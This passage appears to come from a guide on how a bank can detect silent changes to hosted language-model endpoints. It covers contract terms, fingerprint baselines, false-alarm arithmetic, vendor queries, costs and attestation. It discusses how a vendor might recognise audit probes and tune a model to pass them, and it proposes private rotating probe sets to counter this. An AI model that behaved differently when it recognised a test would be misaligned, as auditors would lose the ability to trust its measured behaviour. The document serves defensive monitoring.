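| Change notice | Which changes need notice, and how long before | Whether behaviour changed without notice |
| Quantization | The lowest precision the vendor may use | A move to 4 bits more easily than a move to 8 |
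| Audit probes | The right to send probes from ordinary accounts, unannounced, and to keep the answers | Whether the vendor treats known probes differently |

A contract that pins a model name also needs to define what the vendor has pinned. For an open-weight model, the contract can give the precision, the sampling defaults and the hash of the weights, so the bank can build a matching reference. For a closed model, the vendor can at least promise not to retrain, replace or further compress the model under that name.

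The bank would do better to require advance notice only of changes to the weights, precision, system prompt, filters and fallback models, and to have the vendor keep a log of hardware and software changes that the bank can ask for. A large provider's hardware and software change constantly, and if the bank demanded notice of every change, staff would soon stop reading the notices. Some changes can't wait for notice. When Parasail changed hardware because a machine had failed, a contract could have required at most a prompt report afterwards.

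The right to send unannounced probes matters because a vendor that recognises a test can treat it differently. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, network addresses and timing of probes so they blend in with normal traffic. If the contract permits this, the vendor can't later object that the bank's test broke its terms of use. The bank should also require the vendor to answer questions about a suspected change within a fixed time. Chauvin and colleagues asked four hosts about changes, and none gave any details.

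### The baseline at acceptance

The bank should take one baseline fingerprint before the task and safety tests it uses to decide whether to accept the model, and another after them. If the two differ, the vendor may have changed the model during testing, and the test results may come from two different systems.

The probes should use the same account, region and settings as the live service. The bank should keep the raw answers as well as the final statistic, so that it can redo the analysis if a better test appears. It should also set aside part of the baseline to use only when checking an alert.

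Ristea and Mavroudis doubt that existing fingerprints can handle the many configurations behind one OpenAI model name. However, the logprob monitor in section 6 raised no alarms on OpenAI's endpoints, which suggests that a test with a suitable threshold can handle them. The bank should still collect its baseline over several days.

The bank also has to decide who acts on the results. The agencies' April guidance recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of a model's users and have enough standing to force a change. The guidance doesn't cover language models, but the principle works equally well for them. In the division of work below, the service owner is the manager who answers for the complaints tool, and the risk team is independent of that manager:

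| Step | Who decides | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Service owner, after the risk team's review | Test results, raw baseline answers, settings, account and region |
| Contract | Legal team, with the risk team's list of important changes | Signed terms and the agreed reference |
| Scheduled probes | Risk team sets the threshold beforehand | Every result, including passes |
| Confirmation | Engineer on duty | New answers and a check of the bank's own software |
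| Query to the vendor | Vendor manager | The question, the reply and the dates of both |
| Retest | Risk team chooses the tests | Results, filed with the new fingerprint |
| Outcome | Service owner, or a senior risk committee if the risk team objects | The decision, its reasons and any new baseline |

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the bank has 40 endpoints and tests each one daily. That makes 14,600 tests a year, and a 1% false-positive rate produces about 146 false alarms. If each endpoint really changes once a year and the test catches 90% of the changes, it raises 36 real alarms, counting each change once. So 36 of the 182 alarms, or about one in five, are real. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 15 false alarms, and roughly seven alarms in ten are real.

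These shares depend heavily on how often endpoints change. The live audits found about 0.27 suspected changes per endpoint-year at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, and about 2.4 on the inexpensive endpoints that B3IT monitored. If those rates were correct, the 40 endpoints would give:

| Changes per endpoint-year | Changes caught | Real alarms at 1% | Real alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 10 | 6% | 40% |
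| 1 | 36 | 20% | 71% |
| 2.4 | 86 | 37% | 86% |

A bank that mostly uses stable endpoints therefore needs a stricter threshold, or its staff will learn to ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold makes each test less likely to catch a change, but if the change stays in place, the next day's test can still catch it. If the daily chance of detection falls from 90% to 70% and the results are independent from day to day, the bank still has a 97% chance of catching the change within three days. Repeated testing doesn't help with changes that the test can hardly detect.

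Testing more often shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Hourly tests of the same 40 endpoints at a 1% threshold would produce about 3,500 false alarms a year, or nearly ten a day. A bank that wants to test that often should use a sequential test like those in section 2.

### Confirming an alert

A repeat test can remove most false alarms with little extra testing. Suppose the bank follows each of the 182 alarms with a new test that has the same error rates. If the errors are independent, about 32 real changes and one or two false alarms remain, so about 96% of confirmed alarms are real.

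But the errors may not be independent, because an unusual baseline affects every later comparison. If half the false alarms have a lasting cause like this, the repeat test leaves about 74 false alarms, and only about 30% of confirmed alerts are real. The repeat should therefore use new answers, collected at a different time of day, and compare them with the part of the baseline that the bank set aside.

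The engineer should also check whether the bank changed anything, such as a software library, a default setting or a template that inserts the date. If it didn't, other checks may narrow down the cause. Extra tokens on the bill suggest a longer system prompt, and an identity test can show whether the endpoint still behaves like the advertised model. Passing the identity test doesn't mean the alert was false, because many identity tests are designed to ignore small changes.

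### Asking the vendor and testing again

The bank should save its evidence before it contacts the vendor. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the shadow APIs during their audit because contact could have altered the endpoints' behaviour or availability. A reputable host is less likely to react that way, but it might fix an honest mistake before the bank has finished measuring it. If customers could be at risk, the bank should first stop using the endpoint or have staff check every answer, then collect evidence.

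The question to the vendor should be specific, such as "Did the weights, precision, system prompt, filters or routing for this endpoint change between 9 a.m. on Tuesday and 9 a.m. on Wednesday?" This is harder to answer vaguely than "Has the model changed?", and the vendor can check the fingerprint result against its log for that period.

Whatever the vendor replies, the bank has to find out whether the change matters for its own use. For the complaints tool, that means summarising a fixed set of complaints again and repeating the tests for leaks of customer data. The safety tests are necessary even if the summaries are as good as before. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests of shadow APIs, the answers were nearly twice as harmful as the official model's.

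The bank then has three options:

- **Accept the change.** The new fingerprint becomes the baseline for daily tests, and the new safety results apply to that version.
- **Ask for the old version back.** The bank compares the restored endpoint with the original baseline to check that the old behaviour has really returned.
- **Leave.** The bank moves to another host or runs the weights itself. A backup host needs its own acceptance tests, since the results from the old host may not apply to it.

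The software shouldn't make this decision automatically. Stability Monitor's automatic new baselines work well for recording when an endpoint changed, but if the bank relied on them alone, an untested version would become the standard for later comparisons. Several small changes could also add up to a large one. The bank should therefore keep the fingerprint of the last version it accepted and compare the endpoint with that as well.

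### What monitoring costs

Probes cost far less than the staff time spent on alarms. At the prices from the experiments, daily B3IT tests of 40 endpoints would cost about $4 a year. Daily Stability Monitor fingerprints, at 800 requests each, would cost about $2,100, assuming 20-token prompts, ten-token answers, and prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Daily KBF audits, at $0.24 to $0.67 each, would cost between $3,500 and $9,800.

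If investigating one alarm takes two hours at $100 an hour, the 146 false alarms cost $29,200 a year. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would save about $26,000 of that, so a bank could reasonably spend another $2,000 on probes to achieve it. Repeating an 800-request fingerprint after each of the 182 alarms would cost about $26.

Retesting costs more. If a full set of task and safety tests costs $4,000, retesting after each of the 36 detected changes costs $144,000, while retesting every endpoint monthly would cost $1.92 million. Fingerprints save the most money by showing when a retest is unnecessary. They will miss some changes, so the bank still needs occasional scheduled retests, but testing each endpoint once a year would add only $160,000.

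The bank can reduce these costs further by running a short test first and the full set only if the short test finds a problem or the endpoint is important. The April guidance similarly allows a bank to simply identify the models it considers immaterial and watch for conditions that would make them material.

### What an alert is worth in a dispute

If the bank accuses the vendor of breaking the contract, a single low p-value will not be persuasive. With 14,600 tests a year, about 15 will have a p-value below 0.001 even if no endpoint changes. The vendor can fairly ask how many tests the bank ran before it found this one. To keep the chance of any false accusation in a year below 5%, the bank would need a p-value below about 0.0000034. A permutation test needs roughly 300,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that low, which takes little compute, but it also needs enough answers. B3IT's usual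 15 are too few, so the bank should collect a much larger sample once it expects a dispute.

If the bank kept a complete log of results, an outside expert can see that the endpoint passed for months, failed on a certain date and kept failing, which is much better evidence than a failure on a single day. The evidence is stronger still if the expert can repeat the test from a separate account while the endpoint is still failing.

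Even strong evidence of a difference may not show a breach, because it doesn't identify the cause. The bank should therefore claim only what it measured, as Zhang and colleagues did with the resellers. For example, it can defend the claim that the endpoint's answers changed on 3 March and no longer match the agreed reference, but it would need the vendor's records or an admission to claim that the vendor secretly replaced the model to save money.

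The parties can avoid much of this argument by putting the test in the contract. They can agree on the reference, the probes, the number of answers and the threshold. They can also agree on what happens after a failure, such as a duty to explain, a refund or a right to end the contract. The bank then has to show only that the endpoint failed the test, and doesn't have to prove why.

With this solution, the vendor knows the probes and can tune the model to pass them. Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the private probes show a change but the public ones don't, the vendor may have adapted to the public set. The private probes may also be more sensitive, so the bank should test beforehand how both sets respond to the same changes.

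If the probes are private, the vendor may suspect that the bank chose them after seeing the answers. To prevent this, the bank can give a neutral party a hash of the probes and the planned analysis before it runs the test. When the bank later reveals them, anyone can check that they match the hash.

### Combining the controls

Fingerprints, evaluations and attestation detect different problems:

| Event | What is most likely to reveal it |
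|---|---|
| The host switches to a much smaller model | Fingerprint or attestation |
| The host moves from 16-bit to 8-bit weights | Attestation, and sometimes a fingerprint |
| The provider edits a system prompt that the attestation doesn't cover | Fingerprint |
| The provider tunes a new version to pass known probes | Attestation, and perhaps private probes |
| The model was unsafe from the first day | Safety tests |

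Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for important regulatory decisions and fingerprints for continuous monitoring. They argue that only attestation can guarantee that an audit remains valid when the provider has a reason to hide changes. They are right that only attestation gives proof, but few customers can make a provider offer it. Contract penalties give the provider a reason not to hide changes, and fingerprints make the customer more likely to discover a breach of contract.

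The controls a bank needs depend on what the model is allowed to do. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. For the drafting model, daily probes and the vendor's promise to give notice of changes may be enough. If the payments agent relies on a hosted model and the vendor will offer neither attestation nor a pinned version, the bank has a good reason to run an open-weight model itself, so that it can check the hash each time the model loads.
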